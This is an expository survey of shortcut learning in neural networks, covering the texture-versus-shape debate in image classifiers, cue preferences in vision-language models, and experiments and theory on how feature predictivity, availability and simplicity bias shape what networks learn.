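The best-known claim about what image classifiers rely on comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They wanted to know whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by surface texture, such as fur or skin. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture in the visual style of another, to make images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks classified 1,280 of these images into 16 categories. *Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

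shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks.

One explanation is that ImageNet rarely requires more than local detail. A version of ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for the full network. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, in which every image has the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helps identify the class. When trained and tested on these images, the patch-based network scored 10.0% on the same measure and the full network 79.0%. Training on Stylized-ImageNet also raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%, which shows that a preference for texture is not built into the architecture.

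### Removing cues instead of opposing them

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original result. They point out that the "texture" in the conflict images also contains colour and pieces of shape. This texture covers both the object and the background, so there is more of it than of the shape cue. The human participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

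Two other papers give evidence for the point about backgrounds. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rises linearly as a textured background gradually replaces a blank one. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture from the test images raised the measured shape bias about as much as training on stylised images did.

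Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy a network kept. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid destroys the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts of the object. To weaken texture, they smoothed the image with a filter that mostly preserves edges. Twenty people classified the same images, this time by clicking on words.

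| | Outline disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

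Shuffling the pieces of each image reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 28% of the original, even though each piece kept its texture. A network that recognised objects by texture alone should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 relied mainly on *local shape*, meaning the parts of an object rather than its whole outline.

The results still don't fully support the title of their paper. Weakening texture cut the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and had almost no effect on people's accuracy, and the filter removed only about half the texture by the paper's own measures. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, which may lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of cue can be removed cleanly, and that some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble the shuffling.

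In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both methods. Even people often disagreed about which texture a conflict image contained. The shape-bias formula also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. They built a new test with clean images of each cue, and on it ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference. On the older conflict images it was 0.77.

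Kim and colleagues show the network one cue at a time, so their figure measures how well it can use each cue, whereas the figure from the conflict images measures which cue it follows when both are present. A network could recognise shapes and textures equally well and still classify by texture whenever the two disagree.

Part of the original finding still holds, since older CNNs depend on local detail much more than people do and tend to follow texture when it fills an image. But CNNs are not texture-biased by nature, because the same architecture behaves differently after different training. Reliance on texture also depends on the data. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on photographs taken from above, weakening the texture harmed performance much more than it did for ordinary photographs.

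### Newer vision models

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard image networks still mostly follow texture when an image's texture and shape suggest different classes, and that using language during training makes them rely more on shape.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, tend by contrast to favor shape over texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of them on the original conflict images. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50 but well below people. Changing the wording of the question could move it as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Because the preference changes with the question, it is hard to describe as one fixed rule that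 the network has learned.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, extended the idea to seven kinds of conflict and found no profile that all models share. When a picture of one object had the name of another written across it, Gemma-4-12B answered with the object 93.4% of the time and InternVL3.5-8B 56.7%, compared with 67.5% for people. Instructions to use the text or the object worked almost perfectly, but instructions to favour fine or coarse detail had much less effect.

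Gavrikov and colleagues do not call any of these preferences wrong in itself. A model that processes documents should read the words in an image, but someone can fool a model that reads them by writing a false label on an object.

### Who decides what was intended?

The texture experiments have the same difficulty. The instructions for the original conflict images told people there was "no right or wrong answer". A network that labels a cat with elephant skin an elephant has therefore made a mistake only if we have already decided that shape should determine the label.

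Silhouettes are a better test in this respect, because a rule based on shape would still work on them. People recognised silhouettes far more often than the CNNs did. But Geirhos and colleagues caution that CNNs perform badly on any unfamiliar kind of image, so this failure is not clear proof of a texture shortcut either.

In the taxonomy paper, Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder" and that for complex problems it is mostly impossible to write down. If the Waterbirds task were to identify the habitat, using the background would be the intended rule and using the bird would be the shortcut. Likewise, texture may be the right cue for telling farmland from housing in an aerial photograph.

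The term is therefore relative but not arbitrary, because once someone has stated the task and the conditions in which a model should work, we can test whether its rule fails there. People often leave the conditions unstated. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Since hospitals everywhere use such tubes, the network might pass a test at a new hospital. But it would miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need a diagnosis.

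In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues say a model takes a shortcut whenever it bases its decisions on a feature that is irrelevant to the task, whether or not this makes it fail. A bird classifier that uses the background therefore takes a shortcut even if it will only ever see birds in their usual habitats. Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, it takes a shortcut only if it fails in some conditions where we want it to work.

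The two definitions also differ on HANS. The words in both sentences are clearly relevant to whether one sentence follows from the other, and BERT erred because it made too little use of how the words fit together. This is a shortcut under the relevance definition only if we treat word overlap as a separate, irrelevant feature. We don't have to make that decision under the definition based on failure. That definition also keeps the learned rule separate from the data, so it is more useful for asking whether shortcuts and dataset bias can occur without each other.

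### What makes a correlation spurious?

Ye and colleagues' survey requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object to this definition, and the stars-and-moons example supports their objection. Location predicts the label perfectly in the training images, so under that definition the standard example of a shortcut would involve no spurious correlation.

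We could read "non-predictive" more generously, to mean that the attribute stops predicting the label when conditions change. Ye and colleagues say elsewhere that spurious correlations tend to change this way. The word can hardly mean non-predictive in the training data, since the background in Waterbirds predicts the label for 95% of the training images. But on this reading the definition no longer describes the training set alone, and it has to specify which changes count.

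Bell and Wang show how a single cue can be "spurious" in several senses of the word. The hospital cue in the pneumonia study is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise, is not one a doctor would use and could lead to harm, which may be why it is such a popular example.

Other cases fit one meaning but not another. The moon's phase affects both the tides and how bright the night is, so tides and moonlight are correlated although neither causes the other. Their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, and a model could reasonably use moonlight to predict the tides. The chest tube is a consequence of the collapsed lung and may be a reliable sign of it in every hospital, yet relying on it could harm patients. Texture is a real property of an elephant, so the main complaint about a network that relies on it may be that people don't do the same.

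Generalisation is not an absolute standard either. Bell and Wang note that any correlation fails on some imaginable data, so a rule that had to work on all possible data could not use correlations. They find that researchers rarely specify which new conditions a model should handle. For an image classifier, these might be photographs from another city or another continent, and a correlation that holds across cities may fail across continents.

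## Do networks use an easy feature when a better one is available?

A network trained on ImageNet may rely on texture because texture predicts the labels well, or because texture is easier to learn than shape. These explanations are hard to separate using photographs, because nobody knows exactly how well each property predicts the label. Researchers have therefore built datasets in which they control how predictive each property is.

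*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the input, regardless of its predictivity. If predictivity alone decided which features a network used, the network would rely on the most reliable feature or the best combination of several. The experiments test whether availability also matters and whether it can outweigh predictivity.

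### Counting the pieces of a boundary

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the boundary a classifier needs to separate two classes using that feature. The fewer straight pieces the boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows, the simpler the feature.

Each example in their main datasets is a list of 50 numbers, and each number is a feature. For a *linear* feature, one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut separates them. For a *slab* feature, the two classes alternate along the number line in intervals called slabs, so five slabs need four cuts and seven need six. Any one feature is enough to determine the label. Shah and colleagues also rotated the data at random, so that each input to the network was a mixture of all 50 features.

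The experiments used a randomisation test to find out which features a trained network relied on. The test replaced a feature's values in the test examples with values drawn at random from the whole dataset, which keeps the usual range of values but breaks the link with the label. If the network then does no better than guessing, its answers depend entirely on that feature. If neither its answers nor its confidence changes, it doesn't use the feature.

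The table gives a score that is 1 when a network separates the classes perfectly and 0.5 when it guesses.

| Simplest feature | Other features | Score with the simplest feature randomised | Score with all the others randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear | 49 with five slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One with five slabs | 49 with seven slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digit | Photograph of a vehicle | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

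On the lists of numbers, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used only the simplest feature. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature and trained the same networks on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so the slabs were not too hard for them to learn. Even with 249 slab features and one linear feature, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the linear one.

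For the experiment in the last row of the table, Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on top of a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class showed a zero above a car, and the other showed a one above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these pairs perfectly, and replacing the photographs at random did not change their answers. They also computed a small disturbance that disrupts one of these networks' answers on images in general. The disturbance could alter any part of the picture, but 99.3% of it fell on the digit.

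The networks ignored a lot of useful information, since a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But the digits alone were enough for 100%, so the simpler feature was also slightly better in this experiment. The experiment shows that networks can leave redundant evidence unused, but not that they pass over a more reliable feature.

Redundant evidence can still be valuable. A classifier that combined all 50 numbers would have a large *margin*, with the examples far from the boundary on the correct side. Changing its answer would require disturbing many features at once, whereas a small disturbance of one feature is enough to change the answer of a network that uses only that feature.

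### What Shah and colleagues proved

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified dataset. Each example has one linear feature, one three-slab feature, and many noise inputs. The linear feature is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The slab feature is 0 for one class and randomly 1 or −1 for the other. Either feature alone determines the label.

The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their total input is negative. If gradient descent trains this network from small random weights on enough examples, then after a fixed number of steps the network will very probably make almost no errors on new data and rely almost entirely on the linear feature. With d inputs, the weights on the linear feature will be larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly √d. The weights on the slab feature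 will hardly have moved from their random starting values.

The slab feature averages zero in both classes, so it has no correlation with the label until the network computes something nonlinear from it, such as its absolute value. The linear feature is useful from the first step. The result holds even if the classes are much closer together on the linear feature than on the slab feature, and even for very large hidden layers. However, it covers a narrow case, because it assumes a particular loss function, particular starting weights and a short period of training.

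### When the easy feature is less reliable

To test whether networks would ignore a better feature, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature unreliable. In 10% of the examples, they drew its value from a narrow band around zero, where it was unrelated to the label. A classifier that used only this feature could get half of those examples right by chance, so it could reach 95% accuracy overall. Each of the other 49 features had seven slabs and still predicted the label perfectly.

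Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks of different sizes, using the best of many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each. The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, but about 50% when the linear feature was randomised. They had therefore relied on the linear feature, which was 95% accurate, and ignored 49 features that predicted the label perfectly. The same networks reached 100% when the linear feature was absent, so adding a useful but imperfect feature made them worse.

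This failure shows up on an i.i.d. test, unlike the reliance on location in the stars-and-moons images. Training accuracies ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%, higher than the linear feature alone allows. The networks apparently memorised most of the exceptions, much as Sagawa and colleagues' networks fitted the rare combinations in Waterbirds without learning to recognise new examples of them.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a similar trade-off using 32-bit strings. A network could compute the easy feature from the first 16 bits with a weighted sum. The hard feature, in the other 16, required an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute. Hermann and Lampinen kept the hard feature matching the label 90% of the time and varied the easy feature's match rate from 50% to 100%. A five-layer network relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one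 even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

But they used only 256 training examples, and a hard feature may need more than that. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, varied the amount of data as well. The features are *parities*, so the label depends on whether a hidden subset of about half of a string's bits contains an odd number of ones. Leaving out one bit of the subset makes the others useless. A longer string makes the feature less available, and random errors make it less predictive, so an experimenter can set availability and predictiveness separately.

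In one experiment, the data contained an 8-bit feature with 85% predictivity and another feature of 6 to 12 bits with predictivity from 50% to 100%. With at least 80,000 training examples, both a small transformer and a plain fully connected network learned to use the more predictive feature in every case. Availability can therefore decide which feature a network uses when data are scarce, but it matters much less with plentiful data.

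More data did not always help, though. Paren also combined five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with one perfect feature that was harder to extract. With 8,000 examples, both the fully connected network and the transformer fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they struggled to use the perfect feature once it had ten or more bits, or fourteen when the easy features had only two bits each. In a separate experiment with no other features, both had learned a perfect 16-bit feature from 8,000 examples. So the weak features, or at least the extra inputs they brought, made the perfect feature harder to learn. When Paren instead supplied an endless stream of new examples, the fully connected network improved, but the transformer often did worse and failed to learn the hardest versions of the perfect feature.

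Across these experiments, the transformer did better with unreliable features and the fully connected network did better with complex ones. The transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the difference may not come from the architecture alone. Some failures reflect slow learning within a limited number of training steps, so longer training might remove them.

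Noise can also make a simple rule predict the labels as well as the true one. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, randomly flipped some of the input bits during training and tested networks on clean inputs. Transformers recovered the true rule when it was a parity, or a majority vote among an odd number of bits. They usually failed when it was a random function of a few bits, despite near-optimal accuracy on noisy data. The best rule for noisy inputs is often simpler than the rule that produced the labels, and the transformers tended to learn the simpler one. Availability did not override predictivity here, because the true rule had little or no advantage on the noisy training data. Recurrent networks without the same tendency towards simple functions also failed, but for other reasons.

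### Which cue wins when all are equally reliable?

When several cues predict the label perfectly, differences in predictivity can't explain which one a network uses. Hermann and Lampinen studied this situation using images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They matched two of these properties in the training images, so that every triangle might be red, for example. They then tested how well a linear classifier could identify each property from the trained network's internal activity.

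Colour was easier to read than shape when the two were matched, and shape was easier to read than texture. The order was the same in two quite different convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and in untrained networks, whose weights are random. The linear classifier could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Examining a network before training may therefore be a low-compute way to predict which features it will favour. These measurements concern what a network represents, which is related to, but not the same as, what its answers depend on.

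*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) uses networks' answers to identify the cues they follow. In one of the training sets, an object's colour, shape, size and orientation all indicated the same label. The researchers then tested the networks on every combination of these properties. Suppose small size, triangular shape and blue colour each indicate a different class in the training data. A network's answer to a small blue triangle then shows which of the three cues it follows.

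Three types of network, including a vision transformer, followed colour almost without exception. One of them, a ResNet, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The result hardly varied across ten random initialisations. When colour was left out of the matched cues, size became the dominant cue.

Scimeca and colleagues estimated the complexity of each cue by finding the smallest ResNet that could learn to classify by that cue alone with less than 1% training error. About 1,200 parameters were enough for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, while even 273,000 were too few for orientation. This order matches the order in which the ResNet used the cues.

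They also took networks that already classified by a less favoured cue, disturbed their weights, and resumed training on the data with matched cues. The larger the disturbance, the more the networks came to rely on colour. Networks that already classified by colour returned to it even after large disturbances. The starting point therefore affects which cue a network uses, but more starting points lead to colour than to a less favoured cue.

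The preferences were weaker on photographs of faces, where no single cue dominated as colour had. When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label equally well, the networks tended to rely on ethnicity most, then gender, then age. Even together, these three cues did not seem to explain the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in training, and Scimeca and colleagues suspected that the networks also used another, unlabelled cue. The order is still a practical concern, because an easy cue can be one that a fair system should not use.

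Colour ranked ahead of shape in both studies, but Hermann and Lampinen's networks also favoured shape over texture, whereas older ImageNet networks follow texture when the two conflict. Different training data may explain some of this difference, and the layout of the images probably matters too. Hermann and Lampinen put the texture only on the object, while in Geirhos and colleagues' conflict images it also filled the background. Any ranking of cues therefore applies to the features as they appear in the images tested.

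### Comparing a network with an optimal classifier

A less reliable feature can still improve accuracy when it carries information that the more reliable one lacks, so an optimal classifier would use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relies on the easy feature than an optimal classifier would.

They generated each example in three steps. They first chose a label y, which is 1 or −1. They then drew two numbers, z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the core feature, from normal distributions with means yμ_s and yμ_c and a variance of 1. The two numbers also had a covariance of 0.6 within each class. Finally, they combined the two into an input with 100 dimensions:

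x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factors α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature appears in the input, which Hermann and colleagues call its *amplification*. Predictivity depends only on the means. The larger μ_s is, the more often the sign of z_s matches the label. Multiplying a feature by 10 therefore makes it ten times larger in the input but no more predictive.

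In most of the experiments, the core feature was right 90% of the time. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. That classifier is right 90.7% of the time, barely more often than one that uses the core feature alone.

To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues tested each network on a grid of n = 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. Let ŷ be 1 when the network chooses the positive class and 0 otherwise. Then:

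reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| )

This is 1 if the answers follow only the shortcut feature, −1 if they follow only the core feature, and 0 if they follow both equally. The *shortcut bias* is the difference between the network and the optimal classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

A positive value means the network relies on the shortcut more than it should, although it may still rely mostly on the core feature.

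When each feature was right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one with the larger amplification. When the shortcut feature was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature, even when it was right less often. Hermann and colleagues show one example network with a bias of 0.53.

As with the stars and moons, the outcome depended on the learner as well as the data. On the same dataset, deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks without nonlinear units had relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation for this difference between linear and nonlinear networks.

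They then turned the same two features into pictures, each with a circle and a square placed at random without overlapping. The shortcut feature set the circle's colour, and the core feature set the square's. Hermann and colleagues varied the circle's *pixel footprint*, the number of pixels it covered, up to five times its original size.

When the two colours were equally reliable, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as the circle got larger. When the circle was four times its original size, the network was biased towards it even if the circle's colour was the less reliable cue. If size has the same effect in photographs, it may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which often cover more of a picture than the object does.

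### Simple to compute, or large in the input?

"Easy" means two different things in these experiments. Shah and colleagues' linear feature is easy because a network needs only one straight boundary to use it. The large circle is easy because it covers many pixels, though by Shah and colleagues' definition its colour and the square's colour are equally simple features. The amplified features are also equally simple by that definition, since a straight boundary is enough for both, however large one of them is.

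Hermann and colleagues separately varied how hard a feature was to compute, which they called *nesting*. They passed the core feature through several random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input, so a network had to undo more steps to recover it. When both features had the same amplification, networks favoured the less deeply nested one.

Several results show that networks can favour a simple feature even when it makes up little of the input. In Shah and colleagues' data, 49 slab features made up nearly all of the input, but the networks still used the single linear feature. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) cites evidence that convolutional networks can favour one pixel that gives away the label over the content of an image. The pixel is a tiny part of the image, but reading it takes almost no computation.

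Size helps only when the extra input repeats the same information. Every pixel of a large circle has the same colour, so a network can get the colour from any of them. In Paren's data, a longer parity takes up more of the input but is harder to learn, because the network has to combine all the relevant bits.

Many natural cues are easy in both ways. Colour takes little computation to detect and appears in every pixel of an object. A lake behind a gull is large, and its blue may be simpler to recognise than the shape of the gull's bill. A network that classifies gulls by the lake could be using it because it is large or because it is simple to recognise.

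The slab experiments directly support simplicity bias, while the circle-and-square experiment supports a preference for prominent features. That preference could also be called simplicity bias if "simple" were stretched to include rules with small weights, since a network needs only a small weight to use a large signal. In the slab experiments, "simple" refers instead to the number of pieces in a boundary.

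### Does an easy feature win because the network learns it first?

Networks usually learn easy features earlier, which might itself give those features an advantage. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this by training networks to output two features at once, separately, so that ignoring either would lower accuracy. The easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard one was the parity of four others.

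Lampinen and colleagues trained a four-layer network to identify both an easy feature and a hard one. It learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one more slowly, and eventually identified both with perfect accuracy. The easy feature still explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing while the network learned the hard feature, long after accuracy on the easy feature had reached its maximum.

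Teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap may be an effect of measurement, because a network can compute a parity through different intermediate steps, and a measure of only the final result would miss them. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four relevant bits, the gap disappeared, but only in networks that had learned the hard feature first. The easy feature's advantage therefore seems to come partly from learning order and partly from the variety of ways to compute a hard feature.

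They also found exceptions. Convolutional networks without *residual connections*, which let information skip layers, represented colour most strongly, but ResNets, which have these connections, represented shape most strongly. Both kinds of network learned colour faster. In pictures with three objects, however, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Combining Adam, a common optimiser, with moderate *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, gave the hard feature a slight advantage by the end.

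These networks used all the features correctly, so their internal imbalance was not a shortcut. But it shows that an easy feature can take up more of a network's internal activity even when the features don't compete to predict the same label.

### From constructed data to photographs

Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their results hold more widely, and their explanation of real failures also depends on the hypothesis that spurious features tend to be simple. A constructed dataset can show that ordinary training sometimes produces an extreme preference for simple features, but not how often this happens with photographs or text.

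One reason for caution is that some of the hard features are unusually hard for gradient descent to learn. Computing part of a parity doesn't help a network predict the label, so its loss barely falls until it has learned nearly the whole computation. The core features of a photograph are rarely like this. A bird's bill, neck and feet each give some evidence of its species, and a network can learn them one at a time. We might therefore expect networks to make some use of natural core features, even though they ignore a slab or a parity altogether. The weaker preferences on faces fit this, as does Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector, which appears to have used signs of disease as well as the hospital.

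Some of the pattern also appears in a standard network trained on ImageNet photographs. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* analysed 10,000 of the network's features and measured how much computation each one required. Simpler features dominated early in training, and more complex ones emerged gradually. This is evidence about the order in which the network learns features, and it also shows that the network does learn complex ones.

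Hermann and colleagues tested their account more directly on Waterbirds. They selected training images so that the bird indicated the label 99% of the time, and varied how reliably the background did. As the background became more reliable, a ResNet-18's accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell sharply, and much further than an optimal classifier's would. They found a similar pattern in celebrity photographs, with attractiveness as the label and smiling as the additional cue.

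They concluded that the background must be more available than the bird. By itself, this argument is nearly circular, because it infers availability from the reliance that availability should explain. The optimal classifier also has an advantage over the network, because it receives the exact identity of the bird and background in each picture. A network trained from scratch on 1,200 images may simply be poor at recognising birds.

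A further experiment by Hermann and colleagues gives better evidence. They altered the training images in ways that should make the background harder to use, without changing its predictivity. They enlarged the bird, removed patches of background, turned the background grey, added noise or blurred its fine detail. The networks then generally relied more on the bird. The same happened when they took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained only its final layer on the bird images. Predictivity can't explain the change, because it stayed fixed. But the alterations affect both the size of the background and what a network must compute to recognise it, so they show more clearly that availability matters than that simplicity does.

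In natural datasets, availability is also hard to separate from the composition of the data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) measured predictivity and availability on image datasets that included Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs. The paper treated a feature as available if it aligned with the patterns a network learns fastest. The shortcut features had lower predictivity and higher availability than the core features, as the constructed experiments would suggest.

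But Lim and colleagues also found that a linear network learns a feature faster when more of the training examples share it. A skewed dataset can therefore make a cue more available as well as more predictive. If 95% of waterbirds appear on water, the background may seem easy to learn partly because of how people assembled the dataset.

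## In what sense do networks prefer simple rules, and does the preference always hurt?

Shah and colleagues count a rule as simple if its boundary needs few straight pieces. Researchers also use "simplicity bias" to mean that networks learn certain rules earlier than others, that networks with random weights already compute simple functions, or that a trained network depends on only a small part of its input. These observations need not have the same cause. Researchers blame shortcuts on the preference for simple rules, but they also credit it with helping networks generalise.

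### What networks learn first

A large network can fit a training set with random labels, so in principle it could also memorise real images one by one. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, looked for evidence that it doesn't. They trained a network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points and counted how often it got each example wrong. With real images, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the images with noise, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict. Memorising should work about equally well for any example, so with real images the network was apparently learning patterns that some images fit better than others.

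They also measured the complexity of what a network had learned by searching for small changes to an input that would alter the network's answer. The *critical sample ratio* is the share of examples for which such a change exists, so it is high when the boundaries between classes pass close to many examples. Networks trained on noise had a much higher ratio than networks trained on real images.

When a training set mixes real and noisy examples, networks reach high accuracy on held-out examples early and fit the noise later. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes this to how training updates combine. Updates from noisy examples move the weights in conflicting directions and largely cancel, while updates from examples that share a pattern move them in the same direction.

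"Simple" in this sense means little more than "shared by many examples". A water background is simple because nearly all the waterbird images in the Waterbirds training set have one.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, used a stricter standard. SGD, or *stochastic gradient descent*, is the usual training method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. They asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. Let Y be the label, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer. The explained part is

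μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

Here I(F; Y) is the information that the network's predictions give about the labels, and I(F; Y | L) is the information they add once the linear classifier's predictions are known.

In one task, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a network to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. By the time the network performed as well as a linear classifier, that classifier explained 80% of the network's success. A random classifier that was equally informative about the labels would have explained only 31%. The network then learned more complicated things, but the amount of its success that the linear classifier explained stayed level, even after the network fitted every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues claim only that some linear classifier mostly agrees with the network, and they caution that the network's own boundary may be far from linear.

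*Spectral bias*, the subject of a 2019 paper by Rahaman and colleagues, is also about the order of learning. Any function can be written as a sum of waves, and networks tend to fit the low-frequency waves, which change slowly as the input changes, before the high-frequency ones. A rule with seven slabs has a higher frequency than a rule with a single cut because its answer switches six times along the same line instead of once.

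### Networks that nobody has trained

A preference for simple functions also appears before training starts. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. They measured a function's complexity K by how poorly its string compresses.

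Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had already found that networks with random weights are exponentially more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of a particular function falls roughly as 2^−K. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancel:

(number of functions) × (probability of each) ∝ 2^K × 2^−K = 1

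A random network is therefore about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. A function picked at random from the whole list would almost certainly be complex.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found an even stronger preference in networks with continuous inputs. They evaluated untrained networks on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the output by its frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely. Virtually all ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With other units, such as tanh or sine, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size.

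The two results may differ because one concerns 128 separate inputs and the other a smooth grid. The claim that random networks are simple can therefore mean either that nearly all of them are simple or only that simple functions appear far more often than their small number would suggest.

### Depending on a few directions

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define the bias by how much of the input a trained network uses. Suppose an input has d dimensions. Let P be a projection that keeps only k directions, with k much smaller than d, and let P⊥ keep everything else. The network f has the bias if, for any two examples x₁ and x₂,

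f(P x₁ + P⊥ x₂) ≈ f(x₁)

This means the network's answer hardly changes when we replace everything outside the k directions with material from another example. The definition also requires a separate network trained only on what P⊥ keeps to reach high accuracy. Without that condition, a network that ignored useless pixels would count as biased.

They then proved a theorem about very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The theorem assumes that each input coordinate is a separate feature and that the features are independent given the label. It also assumes that a single threshold can separate the classes on only one feature, called the linear feature. Under certain technical conditions, gradient descent ends at a network that depends only on the linear feature, no matter how many other features could also determine the label.

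The theorem covers many more datasets than the one by Shah and colleagues, but it assumes that the gap between the classes is at least 2 on the linear feature and at most 1 on each of the other features. The linear feature is therefore both simpler and more prominent in the input, and the theorem doesn't separate these two advantages.

Morwani and colleagues report that networks trained on Waterbirds also depend on only a few directions. This alone does not make the networks' rule a shortcut, because those directions could encode the bird rather than the background and still meet the definition.

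### Where the notions disagree

Paren suggests that all these notions measure the information needed to describe a function, so they probably correlate strongly outside carefully constructed examples. The three measures in *Neural Redshift* agree closely, which supports this. But much of the evidence about shortcuts comes from constructed examples, where a function can be simple by one notion and complex by another.

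A network can prefer simple rules under one measure of simplicity but not under another. A parity is simple by description length, because a very short program can check whether the number of ones is odd, but complex by frequency, because flipping any one of the relevant bits reverses the answer. Measures also disagree about slabs. A rule that uses one slab feature depends on a single direction in the input, as does a rule that uses one linear feature, so the two are equally simple under Morwani and colleagues' definition. Under Shah and colleagues' measure, the slab rule is more complex.

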